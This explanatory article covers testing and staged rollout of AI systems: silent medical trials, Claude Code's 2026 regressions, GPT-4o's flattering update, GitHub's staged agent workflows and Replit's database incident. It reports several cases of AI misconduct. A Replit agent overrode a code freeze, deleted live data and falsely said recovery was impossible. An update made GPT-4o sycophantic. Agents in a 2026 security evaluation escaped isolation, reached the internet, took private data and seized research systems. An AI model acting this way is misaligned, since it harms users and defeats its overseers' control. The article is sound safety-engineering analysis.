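But once the model is live, nobody can observe the 10%. The hospital could use last year's rate only if nothing else has changed since then. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the 10% from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors have given it since the model's release. This requires knowing every important reason why some patients get the treatment and others don't, and it is impossible to verify that none is missing. The method has worked in simulations, where the right answer is known.

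A more direct remedy is to hide the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients, who then serve as a control group with clean labels. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the model, since those patients may receive worse care.

High accuracy in live use can be misleading too. If a model predicts which patients with severe brain injuries will die, and doctors stop treating those patients, their deaths will make the model appear right even if some of them would have survived with treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows mathematically when a model can cause harm this way without losing accuracy. It also finds that a drop in the model's ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. A hospital therefore has to check whether patients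 do better when a model is live, as well as whether its predictions are accurate.

In a silent trial, the model doesn't influence the outcomes used to label its predictions, but doctors still do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) explains that doctors can change the outcome after a prediction is made and before it would have come true. If the model predicts septic shock and a doctor who has noticed the same signs prevents it with antibiotics, the researchers will record a false alarm.

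### Silent trials for language models

Some proposals for language models in regulated software use the same sequence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a shadow run, then a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance, during which the company counts errors, safety incidents and near misses. It also says the shadow run can show how the feature affects people's work, which seems only partly right, because the output can't save or waste the time of staff who never see it.

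A silent trial also requires the system to stay the same for months. A language model's supplier may update it during that time, and Abou Mrad and colleagues note that an update can create a new version even if the product's name doesn't change. A hospital that didn't record the version might unknowingly combine results from two different models.

A larger problem is that written text often has no later outcome to check it against. Medical records eventually show whether surgeons operated on a kidney, but no later event in them shows whether a note of a doctor's visit was complete. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a note-writing system that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A doctor would have to compare the note with the conversation to find the omission, and one company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million visits a week.

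Developers therefore use other language models as judges. Eight such judges in one study were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another study, of advice about children's health, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. A hospital that relied on such a judge could extend the silent trial by a year and still not find the missing instructions.

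Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that doctors also review a random sample of the notes that the judge has passed. If 1% of those notes lack an important instruction, doctors would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one, by the same arithmetic as for the refunds. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blind comparison on stored cases followed by a monitored rollout for small, low-risk changes, but would require a test in real clinical work for changes that affect many patients and are hard to reverse. They also want the hospital to decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, and to roll back when that happens even if the judge's scores are still improving.

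Some medical agents talk to patients directly, and one has already interviewed people before their appointments. Silent tests of such agents have the same open-loop limit as silent tests of driving software, because patients never see the agent's questions and so can't answer them.

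## Claude Code in spring 2026: regressions that took weeks to identify

Code is easier to check than a doctor's note because a programmer can run it. Anthropic still took weeks to explain why its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse in spring 2026. Claude Code reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and can work unsupervised for half an hour or more.

Users began complaining about Claude Code in early March. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) puts the delay at seven weeks. All three changes were to the software around the AI model, not the model itself, so developers who called the model directly through its API noticed nothing.

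### The three changes

The first change affected how long Claude reasons before it acts, which users can control by choosing an effort level. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer. In February Anthropic set the default to high, and some users then waited so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had been slightly worse but much faster on most tasks in its internal tests. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Many users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

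On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but removes them from the cache after a period of inactivity. Resuming an idle session would therefore be expensive anyway, and Anthropic planned to shorten the session by deleting the old reasoning once.

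A bug made the software delete the reasoning again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

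The third change came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

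| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Models affected | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower" in internal tests |
| Reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No figure |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% on one evaluation |

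Anthropic's account gives no share of users affected by any of the changes, so it is hard to say how much damage they did.

### Why the causes stayed hidden

Many Anthropic staff were trying out new features in a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. Engineers also tested public versions, but an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. After they started looking for the bug, they needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

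The deletion bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that opens a new session, completes a task and stops would never trigger it. Leaving sessions idle that long was normal for some people, although Anthropic calls it a corner case. Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

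The tests were too narrow to reveal the loss from the third change, and small test sets can't reliably detect a loss of that size anyway. If an agent passes 80% of 200 tasks, chance alone can shift its score by about three percentage points between runs, so a real three-point drop could easily look like bad luck. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentator's article from early April, reports that an independent tracker also missed the earlier problems. It tested Claude Code every day and still rated it as normal.

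The changes also reached different users at different times. In late March, both of the first two changes would have affected a programmer who kept the default effort setting and resumed earlier sessions each morning, but neither would have affected one who had chosen high effort and finished each session in one sitting. None of the three changes was live from 10 to 16 April, when the third began. Anthropic saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

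The first change was less hidden than the other two, because Anthropic knew that it had lowered the default and that this reduced quality somewhat. It needed the five weeks mainly to accept that users disliked the tradeoff.

### What one user's logs showed

Claude Code stores a log of each session on the user's computer, so outsiders could look for the decline themselves. Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions as a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same figures in more detail.

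Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but only two from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user interrupted it about six times as often. These are the most useful figures because a program can count them the same day, without anyone having to judge the code.

The logs are weaker evidence about the cause. They cover four projects and end on 1 April, six days after the second change and before the third. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Laurenzo's team had also set the effort to its maximum, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, so the new default shouldn't have affected them.

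The way benvanik worked also changed. He went from at most three simultaneous sessions in February to five to ten or more in March, and his requests to the model rose about 80-fold. Some of the new work may have needed less reading. Claude wrote the analysis, after deleting most of his January logs, which would have made a better baseline. The count of Claude's attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility, which rose from zero to about ten a day, comes from a script that searches for particular phrases. Benvanik added each phrase after Claude had used it in an incident, so the script was bound to find more in the bad period.

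Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of the analysis on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. The analysis had linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users, and Cherny replied that this update affected only the display. But he also mentioned a 9 February change that let the model decide how long to reason on each turn. He later told a user that Claude had invented facts on turns where it had done no reasoning, even though the user had chosen high effort. A user who switched off the 9 February feature still reported poor results.

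The February change, which Anthropic's post doesn't discuss, fits the timing in the logs better than any of the three causes the post gives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the reported symptoms as closely matching those three causes. That seems to overstate the match, since most of the fall in reading came before the first of them.

### Two earlier cases

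Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar earlier episode, caused by three faults in the systems that run its models. From 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change then raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, and about 30% of Claude Code's users during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word. Anthropic normally tried changes on small canary groups first, but this caught none of the three faults. Its tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed the routing fault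 at its source on 4 September, a month after it began.

OpenAI noticed a bad update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much sooner, but only after releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had done well in tests on stored cases, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' approval. It released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025, decided by 27 April that something was wrong, and on 28 April began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much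 on short-term feedback".

### What a standard canary would have caught

In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, recommends starting a new agent version on 5–10% of traffic and expanding only when quality measurements show no problems. AWS warns against treating a changed instruction as low-risk, and says a team should be able to restore a known-good version within five minutes. Its *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* adds tests that a version must pass before release, with limits on how often it may fail a task or invent facts.

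AWS doesn't say how long to watch the canary, but suppose a team watches it for 24 to 48 hours. The formula from the refund canary implies that, for a product as busy as Claude Code, even 5% of traffic would be more than enough for a fault to occur in that time. It is less certain that anyone would recognise it.

A canary would probably have shown the loss of quality from the lower effort default. Users complained soon after the release, and judging by the logs, Anthropic could have counted interruptions and unread files in the groups with and without the change within a day. But it would also have seen faster answers and lower use of computing power, which were the reasons for the change. A team that already expects a small loss of quality may well continue the rollout after seeing such results. Anthropic could have used the canary to measure the loss, but not to find out whether users would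 accept it.

A check lasting a few minutes would have finished before the deleted-reasoning fault could begin, as happened with Azure Front Door. Two days is long enough for many users to leave a session overnight and return to it, but whether a longer canary caught the fault would depend on which sessions the team compared.

Suppose one session in ten resumes after an hour's pause, and the bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The failure rate across all sessions then rises only from 10% to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 15,000 sessions in each of two equal groups. If it compared only resumed sessions, it would need about 200 in each group, or about 2,000 sessions of all kinds per group.

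Higher request costs were a simpler signal of the bug. Each time the software deleted reasoning, the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, so the request cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A pause normally led to one expensive request, not a long run of them. A canary that tracked the cost of each turn in resumed sessions would very likely have caught the bug within two days, even if nobody had noticed that Claude was forgetful.

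A canary release would probably have missed the harm from the instruction to write less. Shorter answers are quicker to read and cost less, so the obvious measurements would have improved. Anthropic also released the instruction together with a new model, so a comparison with the old version would have mixed the instruction's harm with any gain from the model. Engineers could separate the two by giving both groups the same model and only one group the instruction. If the instruction lowered the share of tasks completed from 80% to 77%, they would need about 3,000 tasks in each group to detect the drop, which is not many for Claude Code. But they would also have to know which tasks had succeeded, and real users' requests don't come with correct answers to check against.

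Tests with known answers are a better tool here if they cover enough kinds of work. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested small changes to instructions on two small models. On a test of answering from sources and citing them, general rules that sounded harmless cut one model's score from 26 out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about answer format improved both models' scores on a data extraction test. A team that ran only the extraction test would have released the stricter instructions without knowing how they affected other kinds of work.

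**The faults of 2025.** A canary could easily have caught the stray Thai characters, but only if someone had set it up to count them. Anthropic added such a check afterwards. The misrouted requests would have been harder to catch, because at 0.8% of traffic they would hardly have changed any average. A canary would have helped more with the later load-balancing change that multiplied them. Checking directly whether each request reached the right kind of server would have been easier than looking for slightly worse answers. The fault that dropped likely words came and went with unrelated conditions, so a canary that showed no problem would have been weak evidence that the fault was absent.

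OpenAI's small A/B test of the GPT-4o update was already much like a canary, and the update passed it. A longer test might have helped, since people can enjoy flattery for a day and tire of it within a week. OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the rollout began, so a 48-hour canary could have ended a day too early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A canary release to 5% of them would have given about 25 million people the flattering version, which is still a lot but far fewer than a full release.

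A quick rollback would have made little difference in most of these cases. AWS's five minutes begin when the team knows it needs to roll back, and Anthropic took weeks to learn that.

### What Anthropic promised

In April Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. For any change that might make the agent less capable, it promised soak periods (another name for bake time), more tests and a gradual rollout.

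These measures suit the second and third changes well. Staff who use the public version for days will leave sessions idle, as customers do, and broader tests had already found the 3% drop. A soak period would help less with a trade-off like the first change, unless Anthropic decides beforehand how much quality it will give up.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the measures have worked, because they never see the faults that a soak period catches. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who claimed that the instructions to be brief were still there after Anthropic announced their removal. The user may have seen a different instruction, since the one he quoted said "short and concise", while the one Anthropic withdrew set word limits.

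InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The deletion bug had also passed several reviews, even though Anthropic seems to take review seriously. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, although the engineers already knew the code contained a bug.

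### The code that users had already accepted

By 20 April Anthropic had undone all three changes, and Claude Code worked as intended again. The code it had written while they were in effect stayed in users' projects. One user on Hacker News wrote that he hadn't known about the lower effort setting until the quality fell sharply, and that repairing the results took him perhaps a day.

He noticed, but other programmers may have accepted an edit that passed their tests and broke something the tests didn't cover. Companies that run Claude Code automatically were in a worse position, since nobody watches each edit. InfoQ quotes a commenter who said that in automated work, a drop in quality stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

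Programmers usually keep every earlier version of their files, so they can undo a bad edit more easily than the refund shop can recover its money. But they first have to find the edit, and other people may have built on it since. As with the refunds, recording which version of the agent made each edit would narrow the search.

Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April. This made up for some of the usage that the deletion bug had wasted, but users still had to find and repair the faulty code themselves.

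## GitHub's steps from report-only to live agents

GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, now offers agents whose changes a project can hold back until people trust them. GitHub (2026) released a technical preview of the feature, called Agentic Workflows, in February. Programmers describe a task in ordinary language, such as sorting new issues (bug reports and requests posted on a project's page), and an agent carries it out. When the public preview opened in June, GitHub (2026) explained that agents can read a project but can't change it by default. They can only request changes, which separate software checks.

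GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends introducing such an agent in up to four steps. First, the agent only reports what it finds. Next, in "staged" mode, it proposes specific changes, which GitHub displays but does not make. In "shadow evaluation", which some projects can skip, it then makes real changes to a disposable repository (a project's store of code and issues). Finally, it changes the live project.

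These names are confusing because GitHub's staged mode is what engineers elsewhere call shadow mode. In GitHub's shadow evaluation, the agent actually makes its changes, but to a substitute target, which is closer to a test in a staging environment.

### One task through the four steps

Suppose a project receives 40 new issues a day, four of which repeat earlier reports. The maintainers want an agent to label these four as duplicates, link each to the earlier report and close it. A wrong closure can be a delayed error. For example, two different bugs may produce the same error message. If the agent closes a report of the new bug as a duplicate of one that is already fixed, the maintainers may not learn of the new bug until more users complain three weeks later.

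In the report-only step, the agent produces a daily list of issues that look like duplicates. The maintainers can quickly see whether it finds any real ones. But if the agent lists two issues as "closely related", they don't know whether it would have closed one of them.

In staged mode, the agent completes its analysis, but GitHub skips every write and shows a preview instead, as GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains. For the duplicates, the maintainers would see the proposed label, comment and closure. GitHub considers this step enough when the main risk is poor judgement.

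Previews don't show how several changes would combine. If two users report the same crash a minute apart, GitHub may run the agent separately on each report. One run proposes closing the first report as a duplicate of the second, and the other proposes the reverse. Each preview looks sensible, but applying both changes would leave no open report of the crash.

In a shadow evaluation, the maintainers would find both issues closed. GitHub recommends this step for testing simultaneous runs, permissions and writes from one repository to another. GitHub's *TrialOps* describes a command that creates a temporary private repository, runs the agent there and saves the results. The maintainers would have to copy the older issues into it, since the agent can't find duplicates in an empty repository. They would also have to make sure the temporary repository was separate from the live project, since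 test environments sometimes aren't.

Nobody outside the project reads the copy, so no user can reply that her crash is a different one until the last step, when the agent closes real issues. The maintainers can reopen an issue in seconds, but a user who has given up on the project may never come back to describe the bug.

GitHub's steps go from the copy to the live project without a canary. The maintainers could add one by letting the agent close issues about only one part of the program. GitHub also doesn't say how long any step should last. A week in staged mode would be too short to reveal the wrongly closed crash report, even if the maintainers read every preview.

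### Recording predictions and corrections

To decide when the agent is ready, the maintainers can compare its proposals with their own decisions. For example, in 30 days of staged mode they might handle 1,200 issues and close 120 as duplicates, while the agent proposes closing 110, including 100 of those 120. The maintainers kept open ten of the 110 issues the agent wanted to close, or about 9%. This error rate is more useful than the overall agreement rate, which is 97.5% (1,170 issues) but would be 90% even for an agent that never closed anything.

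Agreement between the previews and the maintainers' decisions can also be misleading if the maintainers read the previews first. A maintainer who has just read a plausible preview may close the issue because of it. Silent medical trials avoid this by hiding the model's predictions from doctors. Maintainers should likewise decide on an issue before they read the preview.

GitHub advises projects to store each prediction when the agent makes it, rather than reconstruct it later from logs. GitHub's *CorrectionOps*, a guide to learning from people's corrections, gives an example record with the source item's identifier, the predicted action, the instruction version and the time. Storing the prediction matters for late errors because, by the time the maintainers discover the second bug, the user may have edited her report and the agent's instructions may have changed, so running the agent again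 might give a different answer.

GitHub also suggests recording whether each correction came from a person or a program, whether that source is trusted, and what role the repository it came from plays. For example, many projects use a program that closes any issue after 60 days without activity. If the maintainers counted those closures as human decisions, they would wrongly conclude that the agent had been right to propose closing the same issues. Similarly, a change that someone makes in the shadow repository shouldn't count as a decision about the live project.

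A program then compares the predictions with the later decisions. After that, an agent looks for patterns and suggests better instructions. GitHub's guide recommends this order because the comparison doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. If the maintainers adopt the new instructions, the earlier month's results are only weak evidence of how the agent will behave.

The maintainers have less evidence about the agent's mistakes once it is live. In staged mode they decide every issue themselves, so they notice all ten disagreements. In live use the agent closes those ten issues, and perhaps three users object. The measured error rate falls from 9% to under 3% even though the agent hasn't improved.

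### Invented replies from tools

The duplicate task is easy to stage because the agent can decide everything before it changes anything. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, software records the writes an agent requests, and a separate program with the necessary permissions checks them and carries them out. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, a guide from a software consultancy, adds that the program does this only at the end of a workflow. Even a live agent therefore doesn't see the results of its writes during its run, so a staged run should lead to much the same decisions as a live one.

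The disadvantage is that later steps can't use the result. GitHub's specification provides placeholders for things that don't exist yet, so a comment can refer to an issue the agent has asked to create. If a step needs the actual result, SSW advises moving that step to a second workflow. In staged mode the first workflow creates nothing, so the second has nothing to work on.

Agents often receive a reply after each tool call and use it to choose the next call. For example, an agent that merges duplicate issues creates a summary issue, receives its number, assigns the issue to a developer, posts the number on the older reports and closes them. If the maintainers suppress the first write, the agent has no number to post. They can stop the run or supply a reply from another source.

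| At each write | What the agent receives | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Nothing | Every later step |
| Return a fixed reply | The same "success" each time | Refusals, failures and any step that reads the change back |
| Simulate the service | A reply that takes earlier writes into account | Anything the simulation gets wrong |
| Write to a copy | A real reply from the same software | People's reactions, connected systems and differences between the copy and the original |

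Stopping works well for the refund agent because its only write comes at the end, but it is nearly useless for the merging agent, which makes its first write before doing most of its work.

A fixed reply lets the run continue, but it can cause or hide mistakes. Suppose the reply is always "success, issue number 1". An agent that opens issue 1 to check its work finds an old question about installation. It may conclude that something went wrong and create the summary again, which it would not have done in live use. The real service might also refuse to assign the issue because the developer has left the project. The fixed reply hides that refusal, so the maintainers don't find out how the agent would handle it.

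A simulated service can store an issue the agent creates and return it when the agent looks for it. But its builders can include only the rules they know about. If they forget that developers can leave, the simulation will accept assignments to developers who have left. Small inaccuracies also add up over a long run. If each reply has an independent 95% chance of matching the real service's, all eight replies in a run with eight writes will match only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

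Writing to a copy solves most of this for GitHub because the copy runs the same software, but it doesn't help much when an agent deals with people. If the agent that negotiates with suppliers sent its emails to a test mailbox, no supplier would answer, so somebody would have to invent the replies. The company could instead give the agent the replies that its human buyer received, but as in shadow driving, these would result from the human's decisions rather than the agent's.

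The problem spreads when agents pass work to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes new employees and must coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. If the company suppresses the personnel agent's write, the other two have no employee to process, and if the company invents an employee record, a mistake in that record affects them both. Reid and colleagues recommend tests that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, because agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. Testing each agent separately with invented replies would miss such failures.

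### A simulated comparison of sandbox and shadow tests

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried to measure how much a shadow run adds to earlier tests. They used a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared 14 new versions of each of these three skills, six sound and eight with planted faults, for 42 in all. Some faulty versions were incompatible with the rest of the system, and others requested more permissions, behaved less safely or made recovery harder.

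A new version first went through automatic compatibility checks, which caught 18 of the 24 faulty versions and rejected no sound ones. It then ran standard tasks in a sandbox, an isolated test with added disturbances such as noise and delays. In the shadow stage, the old and new versions received the same inputs, but only the old one controlled the arm. The researchers repeated the comparison of the sandbox and shadow stages under five sets of random conditions.

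The sandbox made 60% of the detections, and the shadow stage added the other 40%. The sandbox missed every case of a version erratically retrying an action, while the shadow stage found about eight per repetition. The shadow stage also found 17 more cases of behaviour that drifted towards breaking a rule. The paper lists 48 sandbox detections and 25 additional shadow detections, which would be a split of 66% to 34%. The rest of the 40% is probably extra timeouts, for which the paper gives no number.

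These percentages are shares of detections, not of faulty versions. Each repetition had about 80 detections but only 24 faulty versions, so some versions must have triggered several. A company therefore can't conclude that it would release 40% of its faulty agents if it skipped the shadow stage.

Qin and colleagues also estimated that the share of activated versions that behaved unsafely would rise from zero to 6.2% without the shadow stage, and to 12.5% without the sandbox. They calculated these figures mostly from records of the full procedure rather than from new runs. They report in one place that new runs without the shadow stage gave similar results, but elsewhere they list such runs as future work.

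The experiment used no real robot, so even the "live" inputs were simulated. According to the paper, the shadow version acts in a parallel simulator because two versions can't control one arm at the same time. It must have received simulated results, since a version can retry an action only after learning that the action failed. The shadow stage therefore tested the version with invented replies, and its results depended on how realistic those replies were.

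The size of the split also depended on the researchers' choices. They planted the faults, partly to match what their checks measured, and a sandbox with more realistic timing might have found the erratic retries too. The experiment shows that a version can pass an isolated test and still misbehave under different conditions. It gives little evidence about how often that happens to agents that edit records, and none about errors that take weeks to show, because all the faults were visible in the records of the run.

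The procedure also limited how much the arm improved. Without any upgrades, the arm completed 65.5% of its tasks. Immediately installing every new version raised this to 72.9%, but in the last round 60% of the activated versions were unsafe. The full procedure allowed no unsafe versions and reached 67.4%, about a quarter of the improvement. With 15 repetitions, the difference between 67.4% and 72.9% could be due to chance, though the researchers think the procedure may actually lower the completion rate.

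### Four states for a new version

Lonkar proposes that a new version pass through four states. It starts as a candidate, which nobody can change. It becomes audit-passed once it outperforms the current version on fresh cases, loses little on other important measures and satisfies mandatory rules, such as limits on its permissions. It then runs as a canary, and if it meets criteria the company set beforehand, it becomes the committed, permanent version.

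Lonkar prefers shadow mode or human approval for agents that change records rather than only read them, which includes an agent that closes issues. The maintainers might therefore approve each closure at first. A small live canary also seems reasonable, since they can easily reopen an issue.

Lonkar's idea of fresh cases applies to GitHub's method of learning from corrections. If the maintainers rewrite the instructions after studying the ten disputed closures, they need to test the new instructions on issues they didn't use in the rewriting.

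Maintainers also have to avoid checking repeatedly until the agent has a lucky week. The agent in the example proposes about 26 closures a week, and 9% of them are wrong, so it has only about an 8% chance of a week without a mistake. But if the maintainers check every week and make the agent live after its first perfect one, it has about a 65% chance of qualifying within 12 weeks. Lonkar therefore requires either fixed limits or statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

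The judge can be wrong too. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten new versions, some of them harmful, with a judge that overrated every version. When he ignored the judge's bias, at least one harmful version passed in 2,997 of the series. When he estimated the bias by comparing the judge with a more reliable procedure on separate cases, no harmful version passed. But in another test, with only harmful versions, the separate cases made the bias look much smaller than it was, and a harmful version passed in all 3,000 series. Maintainers who check a judge only on easy duplicates could likewise underestimate its bias on difficult ones.

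With this correction, a company in Lonkar's example would need 84,564 cases for each measure to detect a fairly large improvement, and more for every later version. At 40 issues a day, the project would take nearly six years to collect them. It could use old issues that nobody had used to tune the agent, but few projects have that many. Lonkar describes his limits as conservative. A small project would probably have to use a test that needs less data but is less certain, and have a person approve the closures for longer.

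## Staging environments that were not separate: Replit and the 2026 evaluations

Developers who test an agent in a disposable repository assume that nothing it does there can affect the live project. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, made a similar assumption in July 2025. He was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes programs from users' plain-language descriptions, when the agent deleted the app's live database.

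A year later OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted against real organisations. These agents had far more dangerous tasks than Lemkin's agent, and each test had some connection to the outside world.

### The deleted database

Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This answer explains very little, because an agent composes such answers afterwards and may have no information about what caused the action.

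The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its answer nearly stopped Lemkin from recovering the data.

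The agent could delete live data because Replit apps then used one database for both development and real customers, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The shared database was itself a silent error that predated the deletion. For nine days, any trial change the agent made to the data also changed the live data, but nobody noticed until the agent deleted something and Lemkin saw that it was gone.

Sharing a database between testing and production also makes a rollback riskier. The Stack quotes Replit as saying that its rollback restores the database along with the code. If new customers had signed up after the last backup, restoring it would have erased their records too. With two databases, a developer can reset the test one repeatedly without losing customer records.

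### What Replit changed

On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit had already begun to give apps separate development and live databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta feature. Masad also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze, presumably because it restrains the agent only while the user stays in it.

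Replit now states that its agent can't modify the live database, a restriction that would have prevented the deletion. But the agent's work can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes in the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. Suppose the agent deletes a column of delivery notes that appears unused. This does no harm in development, where the notes are invented, but if the user publishes without noticing, the customers' real notes disappear. For structural changes, separation delays the effect on live data until publication, so it helps only if somebody reviews the change first.

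The two databases can also differ in ways that hide errors. Publishing doesn't copy triggers, which are programs that a database runs automatically when its data changes. If an online shop relies on a trigger to reduce the stock count after each sale, the app may work in development but, once published, sell items that are out of stock.

Some older apps may still lack this separation. For apps on Replit's earlier database system, the owner chooses in the publishing settings whether to have a separate live database. An app copied from another may even use the original's development database, and Replit explains how to check by comparing the two apps' database addresses.

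### What separation requires

Replit's remedy keeps test data separate from live data, and the refund shop from the earlier sections would need to do the same. If its trial agent practised on the real order records and marked 50 coats as returned, the live agent might refund all 50.

Separate data is of little use if the trial agent also has the password to the live records. Engineers often create a test environment by copying the live system's settings, which may include its passwords. Suppose a shop's agent finishes its trial by deleting "all test orders", but one setting still points to the live database. The password is valid, so the database accepts the command and deletes real orders. If the agent had only a test password, the command would produce an error message, and the shop would learn about the wrong setting without losing any orders.

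An agent with its own data and passwords can still do harm if it can reach outside services. The shop might copy 200 old refund requests, including the customers' email addresses, and forget that the agent can send email. The agent then processes the copies and emails 200 people promising them money. The shop's live records haven't changed, but the emails can't be unsent, and some customers will expect the shop to pay.

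Queues are easier to overlook. A queue is a list of jobs that one program leaves for another. If the trial agent adds "refund 40 euros" to a queue that the live payment program also reads, the program sends the money, even though the agent never had a payment key.

A shared cache can pass an error on more slowly. Suppose the trial agent stores an invented exchange rate of one Swedish krona to the euro, which values the krona at about ten times its real worth. An hour later, the live agent reads that rate and starts paying Swedish customers ten times too much. The accountants who discover this will probably blame the live agent, although it calculated correctly from the stored rate.

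### Tests that reached real organisations

The 2026 incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a tester asks an agent to attack an invented target to measure what the model could do if someone misused it. Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards for these evaluations. If the agent acts outside the test environment, its actions may be a real attack.

OpenAI disclosed its incident first, announcing on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, explains that many supposedly separate agents had access to the same internal service for installing software, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet. The agents obtained a limited amount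 of Hugging Face's private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, although OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

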